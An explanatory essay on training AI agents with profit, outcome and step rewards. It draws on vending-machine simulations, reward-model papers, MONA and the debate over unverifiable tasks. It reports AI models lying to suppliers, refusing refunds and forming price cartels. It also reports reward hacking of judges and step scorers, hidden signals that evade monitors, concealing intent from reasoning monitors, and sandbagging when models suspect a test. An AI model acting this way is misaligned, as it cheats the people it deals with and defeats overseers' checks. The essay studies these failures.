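| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate shipments, refused most refunds |
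| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected collusion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Invented quotes, avoided refunds, organised a cartel |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices, never accepted collusion |

### Did dishonesty earn the money?

The most successful model in the table never lied, so a high balance doesn't require dishonesty. Andon Labs attributes the best results to steady work throughout the year and low purchase prices, which a model can get by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers. Models also have plenty of room to improve honestly, since Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

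Comparing models doesn't show what training would do, however, because the models differ in ability as well as honesty. The effect of training would depend on how much more the same policy earns when it lies. Opus 5.5's invented price saved 35 cents on each soda. At an illustrative 3,000 sodas a year, that would add $1,050 to the balance.

Ignoring refunds is worth much less than lying about sodas. Opus 5 paid about $1.42 in refunds per Arena game and GPT-5.6 Sol about $109, a difference of roughly $108. If luck gives the yearly balance a standard deviation of $2,000, then by the earlier formula for comparing policies, it takes about 57 runs of each policy to detect the gain from lying about sodas and about 5,400 to detect the gain from ignoring refunds. Training on the balance would probably reinforce false quotes long before it had much effect on refunds.

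A policy might also discover that asking politely for $1.00 works as well as the lie, in which case training would favour neither. Whether training on profit teaches dishonesty depends on which honest alternatives the policy already tries and how well it carries them out.

### Limits of the vending-machine evidence

The samples are small. If Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally likely to form cartels, a gap as large as 9 of 12 runs versus 4 of 12 would still arise by chance about 10% of the time. Counts of broken agreements are also hard to compare, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break, and one long feud can add several to the count.

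The prompt also urges the model to make money. Working with Andon Labs, Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School studied 20 models in a version of the simulation. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that the researchers neither told the agents to cut corners nor forbade it. The agents denied refunds by describing defects as normal variation, invented company policies, and colluded to fix prices. Three of them named their cartel the Bay Street Triumvirate, and it broke up when one member caught another undercutting.

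Soltes called the misconduct deliberate. Explicit rules might have made it rarer. TechRepublic cites another benchmark in which an instruction not to coerce others reduced the worst behaviour in every model tested. But the lack of such rules makes this test more relevant here, because a prompt that mentions only profit resembles a reward that measures only profit.

Many of the models suspected that they were in a simulation. A model that lies to an imaginary wholesaler may not be dishonest elsewhere, just as a poker player who bluffs isn't necessarily dishonest away from the game. According to TechFeed, Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs replies that nobody has established that models separate simulations from reality as reliably as people separate video games from life.

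Suspicion of being tested can also affect a model's behaviour in different ways. Fable 5 used it as an excuse for skipping a refund, while Opus 4.8 sometimes declined to collude on the grounds that the simulation might punish it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the benchmark's own paper. It treated supplier bankruptcies as traps and customer complaints as test questions, placed only small orders, bargained weakly and finished twelfth. So awareness of the test makes the results harder to interpret, but it doesn't clearly make models look worse than they are.

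For training, it matters less whether the model believes its customers are real, because developers would train on simulated businesses anyway and the reward would reinforce a profitable lie in either case. The more serious limitation is that Andon Labs tested finished models. Its results show how models behave when asked to make a profit, but not how they would change if they were trained with profit as the reward.

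### Training for sales, votes and engagement

Batu El and James Zou tested such a change more directly in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained two open models with about 8 billion parameters each to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. A language model playing members of an audience chose between competing messages. The simpler of two methods trained the models on the winning messages, and the other also taught them to predict the audience's comments.

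| Setting | Increase in success | Increase in misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

Misconduct increased even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. The percentages are relative increases, so the largest one could reflect a low starting rate. If 2% of posts had contained disinformation before training, a rise of 188.6% would bring the figure to just under 6%. Populist rhetoric is a matter of style and isn't necessarily dishonest.

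The experiment is good evidence that rewarding success with an audience can make a model less honest, but its design favoured that result. The simulated buyer chooses a pitch but never receives the product, so an exaggeration can win a sale without leading to a return or a bad review. In a vending business that runs for a year, customers at least have time to complain.

Simpler trading algorithms that learn from profit can end up colluding. *The Invisible Handshake*, by Foscari, Guidotti and colleagues, analyses a market with two learning agents, each of which adjusts its strategy to increase its own wealth. The agents come to collude and raise prices above the competitive level. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* also finds that self-interested algorithms learn to coordinate on their own. Fortune (2025) describes this result as price-fixing cartels among trading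 bots in simulated markets.

The prices from the Arena show why such collusion pays. Suppose two sellers buy water at $1.50 and together sell 100 bottles a day. If both charge $2.15, each sells 50 bottles and makes $32.50 a day. A seller who drops to $2.14 takes all the customers and makes $64 a day, but only until the other responds. If a price war then cuts the margin to 5 cents, each makes $2.50 a day. An algorithm that learns from these profits can settle on the high price without exchanging messages with its competitor. Such algorithms are much simpler than language models, so they show which strategy the incentive favours, but not how quickly a language model would learn it.

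### Can the balance include the cost of misconduct?

A defender of money as a reward could answer that honest businesses also respond to incentives. Customers leave shops that refuse refunds, suppliers stop trusting liars, and courts fine cartels. If the simulation included these consequences, misconduct would lower the balance, so training would discourage it.

This works well for refunds. Opus 5 ignored refund emails because it found no clear penalty for doing so, and developers could easily add one. If ignoring a $3.50 claim lost a customer who would have brought in $10 of profit, paying the claim would be more profitable for most of the year. The customer knows about the fault, and a program can record which goods were faulty and which claims went unpaid.

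Other misconduct is harder to notice. A supplier can't easily check a rival's private quote, and people who buy overpriced water see the price but not the agreement behind it. In these cases, the penalty depends on detection. Let *g* be the gain from misconduct, *q* the probability of detection and *F* the fine. On average, misconduct pays whenever:

g > q × F

If a lie gains $1,000 and the chance of detection is 10%, the fine has to exceed $10,000 to make lying unprofitable on average, and no fine is large enough if detection is impossible.

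Even a large enough fine can fail in training. Set it at $12,000, so that the average cost of lying is $1,200 and an agent that wants the highest average balance should be honest. Suppose four of eight simulated years end honestly with $8,000, and in the other four the agent lies and makes $9,000 before any fine. Ignoring all other luck, GRPO gives these average advantages:

| Liars caught | Probability | Honest years | Years with a lie |
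|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.6% | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1 | 29.2% | +0.26 | −0.26 |
| 2 | 4.9% | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| 3 | 0.4% | +0.74 | −0.74 |

Across all groups, the years with a lie have an average advantage of about +0.55, so training makes lying more common even though lying lowers the average balance by $200. This happens because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. A $12,000 fine greatly increases that standard deviation, which shrinks the advantages in its group, but the $1,000 gain isn't shrunk this way in the many groups where nobody gets caught. Random variation in the balances weakens this effect, and a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation avoids it.

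Fines also reward concealment. If the policy learns to hide its lies well enough to halve the chance of detection, the average cost of a $12,000 fine falls to $600, and lying becomes profitable again. Doubling the fine would restore the deterrent but also double the benefit of hiding the next lie. In what may be a related pattern, Fable 5 colluded and lied but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that what Fable 5 refuses to do depends on how easily others could detect the act rather than how much harm it does.

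Adding one cost can also change how agents behave in other parts of their work. Soltes and Jung's simulation charged agents for the tokens they used. According to the Harvard Gazette, agents that had weighed refund requests carefully then began to dismiss most of them, often without reading them properly. The charge was realistic, since computation costs money, but it made careful judgement less profitable.

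Developers have an advantage over a real regulator because they can read everything the agent wrote. Andon Labs counts a false price as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. Applying that rule to every email in thousands of simulated years would make detection much more likely. A person or a model would also have to judge the agent's conduct, so the reward would depend on that judgement as well as on profit.

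## Rewarding the steps as well as the result

A false quote appears in the agent's emails but not in the shop's balance. Developers who can recognise such a step can penalise it directly, but it is hard to find a reliable way to tell good steps from bad ones. They have tried trained models, exact solvers, written criteria and people's predictions, and each method makes different mistakes.

### Models that score each step

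A **process reward model** is a neural network that reads a solution and scores every step. OpenAI built the best-known early example, which Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) describe in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to competition mathematics problems, and people marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They stopped at the first wrong step, so this took about as much effort as judging the solution as a whole. The training set has 800,000 of these marks, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

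The reward model learned to predict the marks. A solution's score is the probability that all its steps are correct, which the researchers calculate by multiplying the probabilities for each step. Ten steps with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If one of those probabilities drops to 0.2, the score falls to about 0.13.

Lightman and colleagues used the scores to choose the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of the chosen solutions were right. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but scoring steps also gave better results in a smaller experiment in which the data were identical.

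These experiments didn't use the scores for reinforcement learning, which tests a reward model much more severely. Choosing among finished solutions can only select mistakes that happen to score well, while training makes such mistakes more common. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes three cases. One policy wrote many thinking steps but avoided solving the problem, another put everything into a single enormous step, and a third replied "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or wrote nothing at all. The first case came from adding up the step scores, which favours writing many safe steps. The paper proposes using a solution's lowest step score instead, and adding a reward for the correct final answer.

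DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1 but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several research projects, lists the company's reasons. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether a step was correct, and it also had its usual objections to learned reward models.

*Reward Under Attack* (2026) notes that developers increasingly use process reward models, despite evidence that these models often respond to superficial consistency rather than to whether one step supports the next. *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using their scores as the main reward, and recent methods tend to add step scores to an outcome reward.

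Han, Shan and colleagues point out in *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (November 2026) that different internal calculations can produce the same text, so a scorer that uses only the text has to reward them equally. Their scorer uses the policy's internal activity, including which earlier words the policy draws on at each point. They add the score to the advantage from the outcome reward and retrain the scorer as the policy changes. The share of problems that the policy solved at least once in eight attempts rose by an average of 2.88 percentage points.

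That gain is modest, and some of it comes from very few problems. On the 2025 AIME, an increase from 20.0% to 26.7% is two more problems out of 30. The scorer also learned by ranking attempts with right answers above attempts with wrong ones, so its standard for good reasoning still comes from final answers.

### How much weight to give the steps

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared mixtures of process and outcome rewards. They trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on grade-school word problems. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in a written reference solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. The outcome reward was 1 for the right answer and 0 otherwise.

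Suppose four of a solution's five steps match the reference, which gives a process reward of 0.8. With a weight of 0.9 on the steps and 0.1 on the answer, the total reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.82 if the answer is right and 0.72 if it is wrong.

| Weight on steps | Weight on answer | Correct answers | Solutions with logically valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 53.8% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.3% | not reported |
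| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.1% | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most correct answers, but the solutions were the least coherent. The model wrote long chains of plausible-looking calculations that often contradicted each other. It helps explain this that a step earned its reward by matching a line in the reference, whether or not it fitted the steps around it. Giving the answer a weight of 0.1 may have been enough to keep the steps consistent.

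The paper's abstract says process-only training produces more valid steps, but its measurements suggest it produces fewer. They cover only 45 questions, and only the gap between 22% and 60% is clearly too large to be chance. The low accuracy with a weight of 0.1 on the steps is hard to explain and could be a random result of the training run. A larger model might behave differently, since a model with half a billion parameters has little capacity to keep track of a long argument.

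The reference solutions also limit where developers can use this reward, because someone has to write them and a correct solution that takes a different approach scores low.

### Steps checked by an exact solver

For some tasks, a conventional program can work out the best next move from any position. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs as step verifiers for three puzzles. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the program searches for the shortest solution. In Sudoku, it finds the digit the rules force. In Minesweeper, it calculates the probability that each hidden square contains a mine.

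A move earns +1 if it is the solver's choice or the solver rates it equally good, 0 if it is another acceptable move, and −1 if it is illegal or, in Sudoku, wrong. The policy proposes four moves from the same position, and training compares each move's reward with the mean of the four. If the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and −1, the mean is 0.25 and the differences are 0.75, 0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. Training makes each move more or less likely in proportion to its difference. One of the best moves then leads to the next position, where the policy proposes four more.

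The researchers trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on each puzzle. The table shows the percentage of games it solved.

| | Sokoban | Sudoku | Minesweeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.2% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Outcome reward | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Step values estimated by playing on | 6.8% | 0% | 3.0% |
| Steps checked by the solver | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |
| The solver itself | 100% | 100% | 78.6% |

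The method in the third row estimates the value of a move by letting the policy play on from it three times. It probably failed because a policy that almost never wins will lose from nearly every position, however good the move was. The solver doesn't depend on the policy's ability to finish the game.

The reward may not account for all of the improvement. The methods used different amounts of computation, and always continuing from one of the best of four moves gave the policy more practice in promising positions.

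Checking steps also helps when a good move can lose the game, as in Minesweeper. The solver can't see the mines, and even the safest square sometimes has one under it, so it loses about a fifth of its games. An outcome reward penalises a good guess that hits a mine, but the step reward gives that guess +1 because it was the best choice given the information available.

Researchers train models on games that programs already play better because they hope the skill will transfer to other tasks. When Yuan and colleagues combined mathematics training with the three games, the average score on seven general reasoning tests was 52.8 with solver-checked steps and 51.3 with outcome rewards for the games, compared with 49.3 without the games. Some of the skill transferred, but most of the benefit of step rewards was limited to the games.

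Few real tasks have a solver. For τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents that use software tools, Yuan and colleagues replaced the solver with an expert language model. This worked better than an outcome reward, but the check then relied on one language model to assess another's actions.

Programs can still check parts of a step when nobody can calculate the best step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives its checks from the kinds of input and output declared for each operation. For example, a payment tool might require an existing invoice number and a positive amount. A program can test both without training data, but it can't determine whether the invoice should have been paid.

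### Rubrics and model judges

To grade a letter to an angry customer, developers can write a rubric and have a language model score the letter against it. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025) was an early paper on this approach. The rubric rewards that reduced miracle steps in mathematics applied the same approach to whole solutions.

A rubric gives the policy credit for partial success. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports gains of up to 11.1 points on a test of following instructions, using only a learned verifier's marks on a checklist. Averaging over several items also evens out some of the verifier's mistakes. But the average can reward a response that fails the most important item. Suppose a letter is graded on whether it answers the question, states the right refund, stays polite and avoids inventing company policy. A letter that invents company policy but meets the other three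 criteria scores 0.75.

Judges also have preferences that the rubric doesn't mention, such as a liking for long or flattering answers. To study how training exploits these, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted preferences that they could measure:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus was 1 if a second judge found a chosen feature, such as praise of the response itself, and 0 otherwise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature. The total reward kept rising while the rubric score levelled off or fell. On a set of medical questions, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training with the ordinary rubric and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

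The policy found a feature sooner when that feature already tended to appear in good answers. Hacking started at step 68 in one run and step 478 in another. If this pattern holds beyond these six runs, policies could first hack the judge preferences that look most reasonable. But the bonus was large, and real judges' preferences may be weaker or may conflict.

Another way to make a judge harder to fool is to have it find possible faults for a separate validator to check. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a critic model reads a response and names the criterion the response most likely fails, and an external validator tests only that criterion. For example, if a biography of Newton gives a doubtful birth year, the critic picks out the year and the validator looks it up. If the year is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the model that wrote the biography gets 0. If the year is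 right, the rewards are reversed. Training improves both models.

The logic is that a response meets all its criteria only if it meets the one it is most likely to fail:

overall mark = lowest of the marks for the separate criteria

With a perfect critic, one check would therefore be as good as checking everything. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model got 88.9% of the claims right in eight-sentence biographies, up from 65.3% before. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks.

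If the critic reports a fault that isn't there, it does no damage, because the validator will reject it. Missing a real fault is more serious, because the writer then gets full reward for a flawed response. RLAC also relies on the validator, which can check a biography against Wikipedia or a program by running tests, but has no reference for checking whether a letter was tactful.

### Training without an outside verifier

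Some recent methods dispense with the separate verifier, though all of them still need a source of truth somewhere. VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, handles questions whose answers are hard to compare by rule. The policy writes its reasoning, then a program inserts the known answer after it and reads off how probable the policy finds that answer:

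reward = P(known answer | question, reasoning)

Suppose that after reasoning, the policy has a 70% chance of writing the right answer. An ordinary verifier would return 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, while VeriFree would return 0.7 every time. The average reward is the same, but VeriFree's is less noisy. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering 14 subject areas, an 8-billion-parameter model reached 67.2% with VeriFree and 65.9% with a language model as verifier. A smaller model did equally well with either.

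VeriFree still needs an answer key with short answers. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. The equivalence with an ordinary verifier also assumes only one way to write the answer. If the key gives 8/5, reasoning that leads the policy to write 1.6 earns too little reward.

A model can also learn by grading its own answers. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers mathematics problems, and a rule-based checker labels the answers right or wrong. The model then sees one of its answers and predicts the label. Its reward depends only on that prediction.

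Training on judging improved the model's own solutions about as much as rewarding correct answers did. With a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy over six tests was 38.4% after training on judging and 38.9% after training on answering, and the model trained on judging used about a quarter as many tokens. The difference was much larger on one of the six tests, the 2025 AIME, where the scores were 11.7% and 18.1%. Training on answering did little to improve judging, and made one of the three models worse at it.

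In this method, the answer key stops a policy from raising its reward by approving whatever it writes. *Soft-SVeRL* tested a policy that served as its own verifier and found that it became too lenient, so its reward rose without a matching improvement unless the researchers took steps to stabilise it.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, went further and used tasks with no answer key. Their method, reinforcement learning with self-verifiable rewards (RLSVR), turns an open task into a game with a hidden fact. In their version, SpyRL, five copies of a model summarise the same report, but one, the spy, receives it with 20% of the text missing. All five then read the summaries and vote on who the spy is. Since the program chose the spy, it can check every vote exactly.

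The writers' rewards depend on the votes. Suppose the spy gets three votes, one of the four other writers gets two, and the rest get none. The four ordinary writers average 0.5 votes, so the spy has 2.5 more than they do. With both of the method's weights set to 1 for simplicity, the rewards are:

spy: −(3 − 0.5) = −2.5

ordinary writer with two votes: 2.5 ÷ 4 − (2 − 0.5) = −0.875

each ordinary writer with no votes: 2.5 ÷ 4 − (0 − 0.5) = +1.125

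The five rewards add up to zero. A writer gets a higher reward when nobody mistakes their summary for one written by someone who was missing pages.

Ten doctoral students compared stories by a 4-billion-parameter model before and after this training. They preferred the trained model's stories in 80% of comparisons on one set of prompts and 85% on another. Wang and colleagues also trained models on rubric scores from GPT-4o, which cost about $900 to generate. SpyRL's stories won about 48% of comparisons against those models, so the game did almost as well without that expense. GPT-4o also judged this comparison, which may have favoured the models trained on its scores.

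However, SpyRL's reward is only partly verifiable. The program can check whether a voter found the spy, but the writers' rewards depend on what the voters believed. A writer who fills a gap with convincing made-up details may escape suspicion, and a dull but complete summary may earn as much as a good one. The game measures whether a text looks well informed, which tracks quality more closely in some tasks than in others. After playing the mathematics version, the model wrote worse stories than before.

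### Approval before the result is known

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) takes a different approach to long tasks. Google DeepMind researchers proposed it in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) to stop policies from learning harmful plans that span several steps. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gains credit from everything that follows it. MONA removes that link and asks an overseer to predict how useful the step will be:

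ordinary training: credit for a step = reward now + later rewards

MONA: credit for a step = reward now + overseer's approval

"Myopic" means that the reward for a step doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. The overseer provides the foresight by judging the step before seeing how the plan turns out. If a step sets up a later trick, the trick's success adds nothing to that step's reward, so training doesn't favour the step unless the overseer also finds it useful.

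In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct tests that almost any program would pass. Under MONA, the test-writing step got no credit for the program's later score. The measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

In a second experiment, the model summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, describing the same finances favourably for one applicant and doubtfully for another. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to how well it decided.

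The experiment is good evidence that outcome rewards can teach hidden signals, but weaker evidence that monitoring causes them. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but when the researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded open mentions, the model still used hints. They suspect that it already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

Training against a monitor still carries the risk that METR warned about. Farquhar and colleagues imagine that an agent trained to make a profit learns to send phishing emails containing ransomware. If the developers penalise it whenever a scanner finds malicious code, it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Baker and colleagues reported in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning can teach it to stop stating them without giving up the behaviour.

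Training with MONA can't discover a good plan that the overseer doesn't recognise. In a 2016 game against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues present MONA as preparation for models whose plans people can't evaluate, and don't recommend it for current systems.

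The approval must also be independent of the actual result. When the researchers based approval on how well a frozen copy of the model finished the task, the hidden signals about nationality returned. MONA also can't prevent a trick that takes only one step, such as flattering a user, and the model still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that a bad step is good.

People can't approve millions of steps, so developers would need to train a model to do it. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried this in a small grid world where an agent can block a camera to score twice. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. With the best learned approval, it still never cheated but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These last runs lasted only about 1,500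 training steps, compared with roughly a million in the original work, so the agent may not have had time to learn. Because the agent did almost nothing in these runs, the absence of cheating is also weak evidence that learned approval prevents it.

### The case for and against supervising the process

The research organisation Ought argued in 2022 that developers should supervise the process rather than the outcome, with AI systems working through steps that people can understand and check. Many important tasks, such as long-range forecasts, produce no result in time for training. More capable systems trained on outcomes may also find more ways to satisfy the measure without doing what people want. Lightman and colleagues add that process supervision directly rewards reasoning that people endorse.

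Critics reply that a judge is easier to fool than a check of the final result. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) rates outcome rewards as the most resistant to hacking, because they depend on the true answer, and says process reward models tend to favour longer outputs. Wang and colleagues, who developed SpyRL, argue that a judge "caps the policy at the evaluator's competence". One of their experiments supports this. When they stopped training the voters, the writers' accuracy on MATH-500 levelled off at about 72%, but it reached 79.5% when the voters kept learning.

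A policy trained on step rewards can become more capable than its judge, because judging a step is often easier than thinking of it. Someone who couldn't draft a contract may still notice an unfair clause. The policy can propose thousands of steps and learn from the ones the judge recognises as good. The judge's ability still limits the policy when a good step looks bad to the judge, as AlphaGo's Move 37 did to many human experts.

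The critics are clearly right about Go, since the final score measures exactly what the players want. But the survey's argument also depends on having a true answer to check against, and a shop's balance isn't one. A model can't flatter a balance, but it can still be rewarded for an undetected lie, just as it might be by a careless judge. Outcome rewards are also limited because they can't teach anything the result doesn't measure.

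The choice depends on which measure makes worse errors on the task, and on whether the two make the same errors. A judge who reads the emails may catch a lie that raises the balance, while a long, empty email that pleases the judge won't increase sales. When the errors differ like this, using both rewards makes more sense than using either alone. Most experiments so far cover puzzles, mathematics and short texts, so they give little indication of how to weight the two rewards for a year of business decisions.

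### Checking the steps of the shop agent

Suppose the developers keep the shop's balance as the main reward and add checks on the steps. Exact checks can cover only what the simulator records.

| Decision | Possible check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Paying an invoice or a valid refund claim | A program compares the payment with the records | Whether the agent should have made the purchase |
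| Quoting a price to a supplier | A program compares the figure with past orders and offers | Misleading claims that contain no figure |
| Restocking the machine | A solver calculates a sensible order from past sales, season and delivery time | Changes in demand that the solver's assumptions leave out |
| Answering a complaint, or vetting a new supplier | A model judge applies a rubric | Faults that the judge tends to overlook |
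| Choosing products, setting prices or expanding | The final balance | Luck, late benefits and hidden harm |

The restocking solver should use only information available to the agent, just as the Minesweeper solver has no access to the mine locations. If it could also use the simulator's data on which supplier will go bankrupt next month, it would penalise a sensible order from a supplier with good references and reward a lucky one from a supplier with none.

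Checking quotes is harder than comparing two numbers because a model first has to find the claim in the email, but that is a narrow task, and a program can do the rest. For example, Opus 5.5 told a supplier that it was already paying $1.00 per soda, when its orders showed $1.35. But a policy trained against this check could switch to "we have more attractive options elsewhere", which misleads the supplier without giving a figure. A critic like the one in RLAC could help by picking out the most suspicious of the year's thousands of messages to examine more closely.

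The developers also have to combine the checks. If they added a dollar to the reward for every polite email, the agent could earn $1,000 by sending a thousand unnecessary ones. Counting only the worst email removes that incentive, but then a single error by the judge can fail the agent. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of good emails at random, an agent that writes 300 good ones has a 5% chance of passing them all. It would be safer to average the scores for style and apply the worst-email rule only to violations that the records can prove.

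The developers could limit the credit given for the balance when a violation is proven, much as *Trade-R1* gated returns by the quality of the reasoning. A year with a proven lie might get a lower reward than any honest year in its group, however much money it made, whereas a large enough profit could outweigh a fine. Lies that the check misses would still be rewarded, so the developers would need to keep testing the check on new emails as the policy changes.

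No program or rubric can determine in advance which products will sell best or whether to buy a second machine. For these decisions, the developers could rely on the balance alone, or follow MONA and ask an experienced shopkeeper to approve each plan before seeing how it turns out. The shopkeeper might reject an odd plan that would have made a lot of money. But even the best models earn far less from the simulated vending machine than a strong human strategy could, so for now an agent limited to plans a good shopkeeper understands would have plenty of room to improve.

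## Whether AI improves only where results can be checked

Many observers expect AI to lag at what people usually call judgement, such as choosing which products to sell or when to buy a second machine. They argue that training on checkable tasks mainly produces skill at checkable tasks, so judgement, taste and strategy will trail mathematics and coding or stop improving. Wei, who proposed the verifier's law, expects a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much smarter at tasks that are easy to verify.

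Helen Toner's *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* divides the issue into two questions. The first is where, beyond mathematics and coding, developers can automatically grade answers to hard problems. The second is how much the gains in those areas carry over to other tasks. AI could improve broadly if developers find ways to grade most work, or if skills learned in a few gradable areas transfer to the rest.

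### Worse, slower or limited

People who say that AI lags on hard-to-check tasks may mean that it is worse at them now, that it is improving at them more slowly, or that it will stop improving at a lower level. The table compares invented scores for a checkable skill, which gains 10 points a year, and judgement, which starts 30 points behind.

| | Now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
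|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable skill | 80 | 90 | 100 | 120 |
| Judgement, improving at the same pace | 50 | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Judgement, improving half as fast | 50 | 55 | 60 | 70 |
| Judgement, levelling off at 70 | 50 | 58 | 63 | 67 |

In the last row, the score after *t* years is 70 − 20e^(−t/2), so it rises at first by 10 points a year and slows as it approaches 70. After one year it is about 2 points below the row with steady progress. Real benchmarks have margins of error about that large, so a year or two of fast progress can't rule out a ceiling.

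The gap can also grow while both skills improve. If judgement improves half as fast as the checkable skill, the gap widens from 30 points to 50 in four years, but judgement still reaches 80, the checkable skill's current level, after six years.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, so the gap they describe doesn't imply a limit on progress. Toby Ord made a stronger prediction in June 2026. He expected skills learned on checkable tasks to transfer weakly to other tasks, and progress on those other tasks to level off at a lower point. This fits his earlier guess that outcome training produces more depth than breadth.

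### The case that progress is broad

In *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, Benjamin Todd (2026) replies that the usual argument rests on confusing being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on harder-to-verify tasks, and gives examples from several fields.

GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in a benchmark of realistic legal work in March 2026, but by November GPT-6.2 completed about 16%. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled during the year. In finance, the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January. Four months later, he said agents were doing in hours or days what used to take people with master's degrees and doctorates weeks or months.

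Todd also points to writing. About 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated, and they bring in about 10% of revenue, up from almost nothing in 2023. In a *New York Times* quiz, readers preferred AI text to passages by authors such as Cormac McCarthy and Ursula Le Guin more than half the time.

These examples are good evidence that AI improves at more than mathematics and coding, but some are weak measures of quality. Sales and spending also depend on price, marketing and how much AI text publishers release. If 20% of books earn 10% of revenue, each earns on average about 44% as much as other books. The two legal scores appear to come from different versions of the benchmark, so changes in the test may explain part of the rise.

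Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast. Todd estimates that four more years of current trends would likely produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks.

Todd's explanation is that verifiability is a matter of degree. The usual training techniques still work on harder-to-verify tasks but take longer, and models also generalise from easier ones. This is more convincing for some tasks than for others, because tasks can be hard to verify for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter on it expects AI to automate tasks that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the other kinds. Developers can pay for more tests of a new material if a laboratory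 can test it in a month. But paying for more opinions on a charity's strategy won't settle what the model should learn if experts disagree about what would make the strategy good.

### A benchmark of arguments

Philosophy should be one of the hardest subjects to grade, because questions such as whether people have free will have no answer key. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, built its LMCA benchmark (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) around the easier question of whether an argument is good. The benchmark has 560 texts that defend a position and 1,461 arguments against them, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026). Experts rate the arguments from 0 to 1 using a detailed rubric.

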